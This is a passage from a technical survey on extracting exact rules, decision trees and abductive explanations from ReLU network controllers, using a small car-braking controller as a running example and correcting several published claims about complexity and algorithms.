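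### What the computation costs

Woods and colleagues make two claims about running time that are both too optimistic. They state that finding the region and its action takes O(1) time, constant regardless of the network's size, because it is equivalent to passing the input through the network. They then count n linear programs for a network with n neurons and conclude that the whole explanation takes O(n) time.

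A forward pass uses every weight, so the amount of computation grows with the number of weights. Chu and colleagues calculate that, with n₁ inputs and layers of n₂, n₃ and so on, finding the pattern takes n₁n₂ + n₂n₃ + … multiplications, up to the last hidden layer. Computing the region's matrices takes more, because each weight multiplies a formula with n₁ coefficients and a constant instead of a single value. For a controller with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four actions, their formulas give 4,608 multiplications for the pattern and another 39,168 for the matrices. Doubling the width of both hidden layers nearly quadruples each figure.

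The linear programs add much more computation. This controller has 128 neuron conditions and three action conditions, so the simple method solves 131 linear programs, each with eight unknowns and 130 conditions. *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022) gives the running time of the simple method as m · LP(d, m), where m is the number of conditions, d is the number of inputs, and LP(d, m) is the time to solve one program. A wider network needs more programs, and each of them is larger. The 131 programs here have about 136,000 coefficients in total, and this number grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the total running time grows at least that fast.

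The paper's claim of constant memory is also wrong, because the list of conditions must be stored and it grows with each added neuron or input. For this controller, the list has 131 conditions of nine numbers each.

A method by Clarkson considerably reduces the work of finding redundant conditions. *Redundancies in Linear Systems with two Variables per Inequality* (Fukuda and Szedlák, 2016) identifies it as the fastest then known. It still solves one linear program per condition, but each program contains at most s conditions, where s is the number that survive in the end. The method keeps a list of conditions known to be essential and tests each new condition against only that list. If the list implies the new condition, the new condition is redundant. Otherwise, the linear program returns a point that violates the new condition, and the method follows a straight line towards that point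 from a point inside the region. The first border the line meets belongs to an essential condition, which is added to the list. The state being explained can serve as the inside point, as long as it is not on a border.

*Combinatorial Redundancy Detection* (2014) gives the running time of Clarkson's method as the time to solve a number of linear programs of the smaller size plus the time to draw these lines. The method saves a lot of time when few conditions remain, as in the region from Xu and colleagues, where only four of the 20 conditions form borders.

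Another shortcut is to find the smallest box that contains the region, which takes two linear programs per input, one for the lowest value and one for the highest. Any condition that holds everywhere in the box is redundant, and checking this takes only simple arithmetic. In the example, the box spans gaps from 4 to 10 and closing speeds from 0 to 6, so g > 3 needs no linear program of its own. Vincent and Schwager found that this method can identify up to 90% of the redundant conditions.

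Even with the corrected complexity estimates, explaining a single state remains feasible for controllers much larger than the example, because no step requires a search through the possible patterns. The "why not" algorithm of Woods and colleagues can require such a search, and the same paper gives its worst-case running time as exponential.

### Inequalities, corners and ranges

A list of inequalities that describes a region is called its H-representation, after the half-spaces that the inequalities define. Listing the region's corners instead gives its V-representation, after "vertices". Avis, Fukuda and Picozzi note that every convex polyhedron has both. In the example, the region has corners at (4, 0), (10, 0), (10, 6), (6, 6) and (4, 4), and it consists of all weighted averages of these five points.

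Corners alone cannot describe an unbounded region. Without the upper limit of 10 on the gap, the example region would extend forever to the right, and its description would also need a ray, a direction in which the region never ends. Corners are also awkward to use as a rule. A person can check a state against v ≤ g at a glance, but checking it against a list of corners requires solving a linear program to find a weighted average of the corners that equals the state.

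Woods and colleagues consider the corner description arguably easier to interpret. They write that it gives the minimum and maximum of each input, that its size doesn't depend on the size of the network, and that a region with D inputs has at most 2^D corners, as many as a D-dimensional cube. The last claim is wrong, because the region above has two inputs and five corners. Each additional border can add corners, so a larger network can produce a longer corner list. As they point out, the number of corners can also grow rapidly with the number of inputs. A box with eight inputs needs only 16 inequalities but has 256 corners.

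The box from the previous subsection lists one range per input, so its size depends only on the number of inputs, but it contains less information than the corners. For the example, it gives the rule "if the gap is between 4 and 10 and the closing speed is between 0 and 6, then cruise". This rule is easy to read but not exact, because the ranges drop the condition v ≤ g. At a gap of 4.1 and a closing speed of 5.9, both inputs are in range, but the controller brakes because the brake score is 5.9 − 4.1 = 1.8 and the cruise score is 4.1 − 3 = 1.1.

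Such states make up only about 0.7% of this box, but they all combine a short gap with a high closing speed, where a wrong prediction of *cruise* is most dangerous. With more inputs, the box can fit the region much worse. With eight inputs, for example, a region could be the corner of its box cut off by a hyperplane through the far ends of the eight edges that meet there. That region fills only 1/40,320 of the box, so almost all the states within the ranges lie outside it.

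Ranges can still supplement the inequalities, for example by showing users roughly where a region lies. Taking the ranges from a box inside the region would also keep the rule exact. In the example, a gap from 6 to 10 and a closing speed from 0 to 6 always means *cruise*, but this rule no longer covers the states with gaps between 4 and 6.

Woods and colleagues prefer the inequalities for showing how the network reached its decision, since each one comes from a particular neuron. The raw list grows in proportion to the size of the network, which worries them, but the number of conditions left after removing redundant ones depends on how many borders the region has.

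### Rules for continuous actions

If the controller outputs a continuous command, the rule needs no inequalities to compare rival actions. Its then-part is the linear formula that the network applies in the region. Vincent and Schwager write this formula as y = Cx + d, where y is the output and C and d come from the same product of masked matrices as the action scores.

Suppose the example controller had a single output u, equal to the brake score minus the cruise score, with positive values applying the brakes and negative values the accelerator. At a gap of 9 and a closing speed of 4, the region is the same as before, and the rule becomes "if g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6 and v ≤ g, then u = 3 − g", which gives a command of −6. Within this region, each extra unit of gap lowers the command by one unit, and the closing speed has no effect. In the region with pattern 111, the law is u = 3v − 2g − 9, so the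 command depends on both inputs. Control engineers can read such a law as they would one they wrote themselves.

Neighbouring laws give the same output on the border they share, so a developer can apply either rule there. For example, the region with pattern 110 has the law u = v − 2g + 3, and at a closing speed of 6 both this law and the one for 111 give 9 − 2g.

Replacing the inequalities with ranges causes more errors in these rules than in action rules, because these rules must give the exact command and not just the better of two actions. In the example's box, the law u = 3 − g is wrong wherever the closing speed exceeds the gap, which is about 5.6% of the box, compared with 0.7% for the action rule. At a gap of 4.1 and a closing speed of 5.9, the law gives −1.1, while the controller's command is +0.7.

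Many controllers pass the final value through another function to keep the command within the limits of the motor or brake. If this function caps the command at a maximum, it is piecewise linear too, and the region splits into one part with the linear law and another with a constant command. If it is a smooth curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, the developer cannot drop it as they could the softmax, because the size of the command matters and not only the order of the outputs. The rule remains exact if its then-part keeps the curve, as in u = tanh(3 − g), but the command is no longer linear in the state.

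## Exact rule lists and trees for a whole controller

The method in the previous section gives a rule for one state at a time. A safety assessor who wants a complete description of the controller needs a rule for every region, so an algorithm first has to find all the regions. A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable activation patterns, which is over a million for 20 neurons and over a trillion for 40, so testing them all soon becomes impossible. Most of these patterns match no input, and practical algorithms save time by skipping them.

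### Marching from region to region

Vincent and Schwager's Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM) algorithm starts in one region and works outward through its neighbours. It keeps one list of patterns to process and another of finished patterns.

1. The algorithm picks a state inside some region, runs the network on it, and puts the pattern on the waiting list.
2. It takes a pattern off the waiting list, writes out the region's inequalities and removes the redundant ones. Each inequality that remains corresponds to a flat side, or face, of the region.
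3. It saves these inequalities together with the region's linear formula.
4. For each face, it works out the pattern on the other side and adds it to the waiting list, unless that pattern is already on one of the lists.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the waiting list is empty.

In the example controller, a march that begins at a gap of 9 and a closing speed of 4 starts with the pattern 010. The region's inner faces lie on the lines v = g, g = 4 and v = 6, and crossing them leads to 110, 000 and 011. From 110 the algorithm reaches 100 and 111, and from 100 it reaches 101. The other inner faces lead to patterns the algorithm has already found, so the march ends with seven regions. It does not cross the outer edges of the square, because no states lie beyond them.

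The march would give wrong results without the redundancy test. In region 000, for example, v ≤ 6 is redundant because v ≤ g ≤ 4. If the algorithm treated v = 6 as a face of this region, it would switch h3 on and add 001, the only pattern that no state produces.

Vincent and Schwager argue that the march reaches every region because shared faces link them all. Their argument requires the set of allowed states to be connected, as the square is.

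Each region is complete once the algorithm has processed it, so a developer can stop the march early and still use the rules found so far. Methods that work through the network layer by layer usually give no usable result until they finish. Vincent and Schwager compared the two approaches on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise uncrewed aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs, five possible advisories and 300 neurons. They tested whether a network ever outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

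Two of the four networks tested failed, and RPM found an offending region in 0.01 seconds, while the fastest exact layer-by-layer method took 5 to 7 seconds. To confirm that the other two passed, RPM had to check every region in the relevant part of the input space. This took 20 seconds for one network and 32 for the other, about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method. In these tests, RPM was therefore faster at finding an exception to a claimed rule but slower at proving that there was none.

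A developer who only wants the braking rules could try to save time by marching only through regions where the controller brakes somewhere. In the example, the march would visit five regions instead of seven. Vincent and Schwager use a similar shortcut for a learned model of an oscillator. It cut the search from 33,946 regions to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one. They could rely on it because they had proved that the set they were looking for was connected. Without such a proof, the march could miss a separate patch of braking states.

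### Which neurons flip at a face

Crossing a face normally flips only the neuron whose inequality defines the face. Sometimes other neurons must flip too, and an algorithm that misses them will produce a pattern that belongs to no region. Vincent and Schwager prove a theorem that identifies the neurons to check by comparing each neuron's inequality in the current region, scaled as in the previous section, with the inequality that defines the face.

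- If the two conditions differ, and the neuron's sum is not zero throughout the region, the neuron keeps its state.
- If the two conditions are the same, or the neuron's sum is zero throughout the region, the neuron may flip. On the other side, its condition must be either the reverse of the face's condition or the trivial 0 ≤ 0, and the algorithm switches the neuron on or off to make this so.

The proof relies on a neuron's sum changing continuously with the state. If the sum is positive or negative in the middle of the face, it has the same sign just beyond the face. If the sum is zero all along the face, the neuron's linear formula on the other side must also be zero on the face, so that formula is a multiple of the face's equation, possibly zero.

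The two identical neurons ReLU(v − 6) from the previous section are a simple example because both switch on at v = 6. Deeper networks add a less obvious case. Suppose the example controller had a second hidden layer with the neuron ReLU(h1). Where the gap exceeds the closing speed, h1 is zero, so the new neuron's sum is zero throughout that region and defines no line. When the closing speed exceeds the gap, both neurons switch on. An algorithm that flipped only h1 would require v ≥ g for h1 and v ≤ g for the new neuron, which leaves the line v = g instead of a region.

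Neurons that must be checked under the theorem do not always flip. For instance, a second-layer neuron ReLU(−h1) is off on both sides of v = g because its sum is never positive. In a 2021 conference paper on the same algorithm, Vincent and Schwager described a simpler rule, which flips every neuron of this kind unless its new condition is trivial. Taken literally, that rule wrongly switches ReLU(−h1) on when the closing speed passes the gap, because the neuron's new condition, g − v ≤ 0, is not trivial. The neuron's sum is negative there, so it should stay off, and the later theorem handles this case correctly.

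Finding the neighbour's pattern is fast because it takes only one check per neuron. Most of the computation goes into solving the linear programs that find the faces.

### Splitting the input space neuron by neuron

*Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) finds the same regions by repeated splitting. Its algorithm starts with the whole input space and takes the neurons of the first layer one at a time. For each piece found so far, it uses a linear program to test whether the neuron's dividing surface passes through the piece. If so, it splits the piece in two. Otherwise it leaves the piece whole.

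In the example, the line v = g splits the square in two, and g = 4 splits both halves. The line v = 6 then splits three of the four pieces and misses the triangle where v ≤ g ≤ 4. This gives seven regions after seven tests.

For a deeper network, the algorithm repeats the splitting inside each region, where the next layer's sums are linear. If the example controller had the second-layer neuron ReLU(h1 + h3 − 1) from the first section, its bent line would split four of the seven regions in two, making eleven in total.

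In the published pseudocode, the algorithm records a 0 for any neuron whose surface misses a piece, even if the neuron is on there. In the example, if the algorithm tested the neurons in the order h3, h1, h2, it would reach the piece where v > 6 and v ≤ g. Every gap in this piece is above 6, so the line g = 4 misses it, and h2 gets a 0 although it is on throughout. Before moving to the next layer, the developer has to evaluate such neurons at one state inside the piece.

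For a given network size, the running time of Balestriero and LeCun's method grows linearly with the number of regions, as they state, because the algorithm needs at most one test per neuron for each final region. Their claim that it also grows linearly with the number of inputs is optimistic, since the time to solve a linear program generally grows faster than that. Different processors can work on different pieces at once, and *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) also addresses parallel enumeration. Vincent and Schwager had already published RPM in 2021 when Balestriero and LeCun called theirs the first exact enumeration method for deep networks.

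RPM helps with writing rules because it produces each region's essential inequalities along the way. The splitting method gives only the patterns, so the developer still has to remove the redundant conditions from each region.

Many researchers had estimated the number of regions by running a network on random inputs and counting the different patterns. Balestriero and LeCun compared this approach with their own on networks with one hidden layer and random weights, giving both the same running time. With two inputs and 256 neurons, sampling found 96% of the regions. With four inputs it found 73%, and with eight inputs and 128 neurons only 35%. Random states tend to land in large regions and miss small ones. Even in the example controller, 100 random states have a 13% chance of missing the region 110, which covers 2% of the square. A rule list built from sampled states can therefore have gaps,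 even if it is exact wherever it applies.

### How many regions there are

The number of regions is usually far below 2^N, where N is the number of hidden neurons. Vincent and Schwager, citing Hanin and Rolnick, write that N^n is a better approximation, where n is the number of inputs. For 20 hidden neurons and two inputs, 2^N is 1,048,576 and N^n is 400. A random network of this size, with two layers of ten neurons, had 166 regions.

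The table lists exact counts from Vincent and Schwager and from Balestriero and LeCun, with the example controller for comparison.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example controller | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Random, two hidden layers | 2 | 20 | 166 |
| Learned oscillator model | 2 | 40 | 248 |
| Ten copies of the oscillator model in sequence | 2 | 400 | 33,946 |
| Random, one hidden layer | 2 | 256 | 631 |
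| Random, one hidden layer | 4 | 256 | 95,954 |
| Random, one hidden layer | 8 | 128 | 386,566 |

The counts for networks with one hidden layer grow roughly as N^n. When Balestriero and LeCun doubled the width from 128 to 256 neurons, the count rose by a factor of 5 with two inputs and 22 with four, compared with 4 and 16 for N^n. But N^n can greatly overestimate the count itself. For eight inputs and 128 neurons, it gives about 7 × 10^16, more than a hundred billion times the number they found.

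Part of the gap probably comes from the area they searched. One of their networks has two inputs, 128 neurons and 127 regions, but 128 different lines cut a plane into at least 129 pieces, so their counts seem to cover only a limited part of the input space. Engineers often want this, because a controller's inputs have physical limits, but a region count is hard to interpret without knowing the range of inputs.

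The largest system that Vincent and Schwager enumerated is based on TaxiNet, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. They joined it to one network that predicts the image from the aircraft's position and heading, and another that predicts the aircraft's motion. The combined network takes the current position and heading and returns the next ones. It has 93,298 regions within 5 metres of the runway's centreline and 15 degrees of its direction. RPM took 44 hours to find them, or about 1.7 seconds per region.

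This count is for the whole loop of camera, controller and aircraft. The controller alone takes an image as input, which contains far more than two numbers, and could have many more regions. 93,298 rules are too many for a person to read, but a program can search them, for example to find every region where the aircraft would drift off the centreline.

Vincent and Schwager report that networks with only a few hundred neurons can have between 100,000 and a million regions in a given input range, and that no known method accurately estimates the number without listing the regions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They also show that even approximating the count is hard with two or more hidden layers. These are worst-case results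 for networks with any number of inputs. With one hidden layer and only two inputs, N neurons can never produce more than 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions, so listing them stays feasible.

Region counts from random networks might not carry over to controllers, because training changes the weights. Cohan and colleagues studied this in the simulated walking and swimming bodies from the first section. Along fixed paths taken from the final policy, the density of regions rose only moderately during training. This is mildly encouraging for rule extraction, although it is weak evidence about regions far from those paths. A developer could also list rules only for the regions that the controller visits, but would then have no rule for an unusual state.

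### Eleven rules for the example controller

Once the regions are known, each region gives one rule for each action the controller takes there. In the example controller, the decision boundary crosses four of the seven regions, so each of those gives one rule for braking and one for cruising. The other three regions give one rule each, for a total of 11. The table omits all redundant conditions, and its last column gives each rule's share of the square of possible states.

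| Pattern | Conditions | Action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | v ≤ g, g ≤ 4 | cruise | 8% |
| 010 | v ≤ g, g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6 | cruise | 34% |
| 011 | v ≤ g, v ≥ 6, 2v < g + 9 | cruise | 7.75% |
| 100 | v ≥ g, g ≤ 4, v < g + 1 | cruise | 4% |
| 110 | v ≥ g, g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6, v < 2g − 3 | cruise | 1.75% |
| 111 | v ≥ g, v ≥ 6, 3v < 2g + 9 | cruise | 2.25% |
| 011 | v ≤ g, 2v > g + 9 | brake | 0.25% |
| 100 | g ≤ 4, v ≤ 6, v > g + 1 | brake | 12% |
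| 101 | g ≤ 4, v ≥ 6 | brake | 16% |
| 110 | g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6, v > 2g − 3 | brake | 0.25% |
| 111 | v ≥ g, g ≥ 4, v ≥ 6, 3v > 2g + 9 | brake | 13.75% |

Six rules are for cruising and five are for braking. Each rule starts with three neuron conditions and one action condition, which makes 44 conditions in total. Removing the redundant ones leaves 32. The list covers every state except those exactly on the decision boundary.

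These rules can be read in any order, unlike many published rule lists, in which a later rule applies only if the earlier ones fail. Two rules can both apply only on a border between regions, where they give the same action because the scores on the two sides agree.

Four of the rules cover about three-quarters of the square, and the two smallest cover 0.25% each. One of these small rules makes the car brake at gaps above 9 when the closing speed is equal to the gap or slightly below it. If 100 test states were chosen at random, there would be a 78% chance that none of them fell under this rule. Some neighbouring rules have the same action and could be merged, as a later section describes.

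### Converting trained networks

Several research groups have built tools that turn a whole network into rules or a tree. The main exact methods date from 2020 to 2023. They differ in the inputs they accept and in whether each rule gives a formula or an action.

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) introduced the Exact-Convertible Decision Tree (EC-DT) for ReLU networks with continuous inputs. Each level of the tree tests whether one hidden neuron is on, so each leaf corresponds to an activation pattern. The algorithm converts each path into inequalities in the original inputs and deletes any path whose inequalities contradict one another. Each remaining path becomes a rule that gives linear formulas for the network's outputs. A developer would still have to compare those outputs to get rules that name an action, like those in the table above.

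Their networks had two hidden layers of five neurons, so a full tree would have 1,024 leaves. After the deletions, an average of 13.4 rules remained for an artificial problem with two inputs and a curved boundary, and 45.7 for a dataset on forged banknotes. They also converted controllers trained by reinforcement learning to steer a simulated sheepdog. These controllers had four inputs and chose among four directions of movement. The converted trees chose the same direction as the network in every sampled state. Trees built by C5, a standard tree-learning algorithm that tests one input at a time, matched the network's choice in 94% of states in one herding task and 93% in the other.

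The C5 trees also had three to four times as many leaves as the exact trees. So for these controllers, the exact description had fewer rules than the approximate one, but its conditions are harder to read because they combine several inputs.

The rule count reported for the artificial problem may be lower than the number of regions. Nguyen and colleagues write that they pruned the trees for this problem after generating them, using the same method as C5, which removes branches on statistical grounds. Without pruning, the conversion is exact. They measured the 100% fidelity on test data, so a missing rule for a region with no test points would not lower it. The printed pseudocode also reverses the conditions, attaching "greater than zero" to neurons that are off and "at most zero" to neurons that are on.

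*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts networks whose inputs are categories, such as colour or size, and whose output is yes or no, into rules. For each neuron in the first layer, the algorithm lists the combinations of input values that force the neuron on and those that force it off. For a neuron in a later layer, it combines the lists of the neurons that feed into it, adds up their formulas, and searches again. In one example, a network with two hidden neurons judges whether a tomato is ripe. The algorithm reduces it to two rules, which classify a tomato as ripe if it is red and medium-sized or if it is red and big.

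The rules are easy to read because each condition names a single input value. However, the developer has to divide continuous inputs into ranges and give the network those ranges instead of the exact numbers. The example controller would have to be retrained to be converted this way, because it responds to differences in gap and speed within any range. The rules would then be exact for the retrained controller, but not for the original.

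Even small networks produced long rule lists. Lal and Mithal trained networks with nine hidden neurons on four datasets and extracted 182, 280, 2,064 and 12,802 rules for a positive answer. The longest list came from census data on income, with nine inputs and 108,864 possible combinations of values. The training data contained only 1,793 distinct positive cases, so the exact list was about seven times as long as a list of those cases. Part of the length comes from the algorithm, which assigns the inputs in a fixed order and so can split one general rule into several narrower ones.

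Keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example cut the income list to 553 rules, which matched the network on 99.2% of test cases. On a dataset about cars, the shortened list agreed with the network on 94.5% of all test cases but on only 53.8% of those the network got wrong, where explanations matter most. A simple version of TREPAN, the tree-growing method from the first section, agreed with it on 38.5% of the same errors. These percentages correspond to 7 and 5 cases out of 13, so the sample was probably tiny and the difference between the two methods means little. The full exact list agrees with the network on all of these cases by construction.

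Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, designed their method specifically for controllers that choose from a list of actions. They produce a soft decision tree, a type of tree whose tests pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a sigmoid. Here the tree compares the result with 0.5, so each test simply asks whether the weighted sum is positive. The algorithm builds the tree from the top and applies three rules at each node:

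- If some hidden neuron can be both on and off among the inputs that reach the node, split on that neuron, taking the earliest layer first.
- If no such neuron is left but more than one action can still win, split on the difference between two action scores.
- If only one action can win, make the node a leaf with that action.

For the example controller, this procedure first tests whether v > g, then whether g > 4, and then, where the first two answers don't settle it, whether v > 6. In the four regions that the decision boundary crosses, it adds a comparison of the two scores. The tree has ten tests and 11 leaves, one for each rule in the table. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 7, a user would follow four tests: 7 > 5, 5 > 4, 7 > 6 and 21 > 19. The last is the score comparison 3v > 2g + 9, which leads to *brake*. A state with a closing speed of 2 and a gap of 3 needs only two tests,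 because every state with v ≤ g ≤ 4 leads to *cruise*.

Chang and colleagues state that the number of tree nodes grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, whereas earlier exact conversions could grow exponentially. This can hold only for a fixed number of inputs, because the tree must have at least one leaf per region, and a single hidden layer of N neurons with N inputs can produce all 2^N activation patterns. A controller with two inputs is therefore much easier to convert than one with twenty, even if both have the same hidden layers.

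| Method | Inputs | Each rule or leaf gives | Tested on | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC-DT, Nguyen and colleagues | continuous | linear formulas for the outputs | classifiers and sheepdog controllers, 10 hidden neurons | 13.4 rules on average for the two-input problem |
| NN2Rules, Lal and Mithal | categories | yes or no | classifiers, 9 hidden neurons | 182 to 12,802 rules for "yes" |
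| Soft decision tree, Chang and colleagues | continuous | an action | Mountain Car and cart-pole controllers | polynomial in layer width |

Chang and colleagues designed their trees for a computer to check, while the original network still controls the system. In their tests, formal verification ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for Mountain Car and twice as fast for cart-pole. Because an exact tree computes the same actions as the network, a proof about the tree also holds for the network, unlike a proof about a distilled tree such as VIPER's.

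## Answering why an action was chosen

A user who asks why the car cruised could simply receive the region rule for the current state. That rule is exact, but it may contain details irrelevant to the action. Woods and colleagues claim that the rule is "minimally complete" once its redundant conditions are removed, meaning that it contains all the information needed to explain the decision and nothing else.

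### Sufficient, irredundant and relevant conditions

Whether the claim is right depends on what the conditions have to be necessary for. It helps to separate three properties:

- A rule is *sufficient* if its conditions guarantee the action.
- A rule is *irredundant* if dropping any one condition would change the set of states it covers.
- A condition is *relevant* if dropping it would lose the guarantee, because the rule would then cover some state where the controller acts differently.

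A relevant condition is never redundant, since dropping it admits at least one new state. But an irredundant condition can be irrelevant, because the controller may take the same action in all the new states.

Suppose the gap is 9 and the closing speed is 0.5. This state falls under the irredundant rule derived earlier, "if g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6 and v ≤ g, then cruise". The table shows the effect of dropping each condition in turn.

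| Condition dropped | States the rule gains | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| g ≥ 4 | gaps below 4 with v ≤ g, where the car also cruises | no |
| v ≤ 6 | some where the car brakes, such as gap 10 and speed 10 | yes |
| v ≤ g | some where the car brakes, such as gap 4 and speed 6 | yes |

The rule includes the condition g ≥ 4 because neuron h2 switches on there, which changes the formula for the cruise score but not the action. Removing this condition increases the rule's coverage from 34% to 42% of the square. The car cruises on 57.75% of the square, so even the wider rule describes only part of the cruising states.

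The region rule is therefore sufficient and irredundant, but one of its conditions is irrelevant to the action, which is what the user asked about. Woods and colleagues justify their claim by correctly noting that the remaining constraints are all "relevant to defining the regions". In their conclusion, they more accurately call the explanations minimally complete "with respect to the network's geometry".

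Deleting conditions does not always produce the shortest answer either. At a closing speed of 0.5, the brake score is at most 0.5 and the cruise score is at least 1, whatever the gap, so the speed alone guarantees cruising. The same is true of any speed below 1. No condition in the region rule involves a speed of 1, so deletions cannot produce this answer. Relevant conditions can also be stricter than necessary. In the shortened rule, v ≤ 6 could be relaxed to v < 9, and the rule would then cover 49.5% of the square.

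Across the 11 rules for the example controller, 11 of the 32 conditions are irrelevant. Removing them changes the braking rule for pattern 111 the most. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 7, this rule lists v ≥ g, g ≥ 4, v ≥ 6 and 3v > 2g + 9, but the last condition alone is enough for the car to brake. Dropping the other three increases the rule's share of the square from 13.75% to 36.7%, which is most of the 42.25% where the car brakes.

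Relevance is harder to test than redundancy. A redundancy test needs only one linear program because it compares inequalities without evaluating the controller's actions. To test relevance, an algorithm must determine whether the controller ever acts differently in the enlarged set, which may span many regions with different formulas. This is a verification problem, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If the developer already has a complete rule list, the algorithm can instead use linear programs to check whether the enlarged set overlaps any rule for another action. In the example, this means checking a cruising rule against the five braking rules.

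Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, also object to explaining a decision by the full activation pattern. Their method selects a connected set of active neurons that strongly favour the chosen class and explains the decision using only the linear formula through those neurons. In their small example, the second input affects the output through two active neurons whose effects cancel, so it drops out of the region's formula even though it raises the neuron that favours the chosen class. The selected formula shows this influence, but it is not the formula the network computes. The method also doesn't check whether the selected neurons guarantee the class, whereas a region rule is sufficient for it.

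### Abductive explanations

An answer can also be a list of inputs (features) whose current values were enough to determine the action. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) compute such lists with formal guarantees in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to facts that would explain it. Here the observation is the action, and the candidate facts are the input values.

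Let κ(x) be the action in state x, and let s be the state to explain. A set E of features is sufficient if, for every state x:

if xᵢ = sᵢ for every feature i in E, then κ(x) = κ(s)

The features outside E can take any allowed values, in any combination. E is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and removing any feature would make it insufficient. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) call a set that is sufficient but not necessarily minimal a weak abductive explanation. They note that other researchers call the minimal kind a "prime implicant explanation" or a "sufficient reason".

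A greedy algorithm finds an abductive explanation by freeing one feature at a time:

1. It fixes every feature at its present value.
2. It frees one feature and asks a verifier whether any state that agrees with s on the features still fixed leads to a different action.
3. If there is no such state, it leaves the feature free. Otherwise, it fixes the feature again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tested every feature once.

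One pass over the features is enough, because freeing more of them only adds states that the guarantee must cover. A feature that had to stay fixed early in the pass must therefore still be fixed at the end. For a controller with eight inputs, the algorithm calls the verifier eight times.

For a ReLU network, Ignatiev and colleagues write each solver call as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The yes-or-no variables, one for each hidden neuron, together make up the activation pattern, so the solver is in effect searching for a region that contains a state where the network chooses a different action. The solver can often rule out many patterns at once, but its worst-case running time is still exponential.

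At a gap of 9 and a closing speed of 0.5, the algorithm first frees the gap. The car never brakes at this speed, so the gap stays free. The algorithm then frees the speed as well, finds states where the car brakes, and fixes the speed again. The answer is that the car cruises because its closing speed is 0.5.

A decision can have several abductive explanations, and the one the algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tests the inputs. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a model takes two integers and outputs 1 if at least one is positive. For the inputs 3 and 2, either value alone guarantees the output. The algorithm lets the first value it tests vary and returns the other as the explanation.

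Alternative explanations can also differ in length. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) give a small network with three inputs, where the first two together form an abductive explanation and the third forms one by itself. They call an explanation *minimal* if no feature can be removed and *minimum* if no other explanation has fewer features. Finding a minimum explanation is much harder than finding a minimal one, and the number of verifier calls can grow exponentially with the number of features.

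*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the guarantee also covers only which action is chosen, not how far its score exceeds the others. At a closing speed of 0.5 and a gap of 9, the example controller's cruise score is 6 points above its brake score. At the same speed and a gap of 0, it is only half a point above. The explanation "v = 0.5" is the same for both states, although a small sensor error could change the action in the second.

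### When the answer is every feature

At a gap of 9 and a closing speed of 4, neither feature alone guarantees that the car cruises. The algorithm finds that the car would brake at a gap of 0 if the gap could vary, or at a speed of 10 if the speed could vary. The only abductive explanation therefore includes both features, so the user learns only that the car cruised because the gap was 9 and the closing speed was 4, which repeats the state.

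The same thing happens on 85% of the square. Speed alone determines the action only when it is below 1 or above 9.5, and the gap alone never does. When a controller has more inputs, the algorithm has more inputs it may be able to remove, but the same problem occurs whenever a distant value of some input could change the action.

One remedy is to consider only states near the present one. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) lets the free features move only within a chosen distance of their present values. The table applies this method to the state with gap 9 and closing speed 4, where the distance limits the change in each input separately.

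| Largest change allowed in each input | Features that must stay fixed |
|---|---|
| less than 3 | none |
| between 3 and 5 | either the gap or the closing speed |
| between 5 and 6 | the closing speed |
| more than 6 | both |

The answer thus depends heavily on a distance that the developer picks. The developer could base it on a physical quantity, such as the sensor's error or the largest change possible before the next decision, and should tell the user which distance was used.

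The same paper speeds up the verifier calls by replacing the network with a smaller one. The method merges neurons that behave alike and bounds the resulting error, so the smaller network outputs a range for each score. If the chosen class's lowest score is at least as high as every other class's highest, the guarantee also holds for the original network. If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, and the method continues with a slightly larger, more precise network. The explanation shrinks as the network grows, until it is minimal for the original. A developer can stop early and still have a sufficient explanation, though it may be longer than necessary.

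Answers can also be long because the standard definition allows combinations of inputs that never occur. Suppose that closing speeds above 6 were impossible at gaps above 8. A gap of 9 would then be enough to guarantee cruising, but an algorithm that didn't account for this limit would still return both gap and closing speed. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such constraints can also greatly increase the number of superfluous explanations. They discard these by comparing coverage, the set of cases that each explanation applies to.

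### Explaining several steps at once

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects the states that follow. A user may want to know why a robot took a whole path and not just one turn. Bassan and colleagues extend abductive explanations to such runs. Suppose that the controller passed through states s₁ to s_k and took actions a₁ to a_k. Let T be the transition relation, which specifies which states can follow which after each action. An explanation is a list of feature sets E₁ to E_k, one per step, that satisfies the following condition for every sequence of states x₁ to x_k that T allows:

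if each xₜ agrees with sₜ on the features in Eₜ, then κ(xₜ) = aₜ at every step t

The transition relation can shorten these explanations. Suppose the example car starts at a gap of 9 and a closing speed of 0.5, and its closing speed stays constant while it cruises. Fixing the speed at the first step also fixes it at the second, so the speed at the first step alone explains both actions. If the algorithm explained each step separately, it would list the speed twice.

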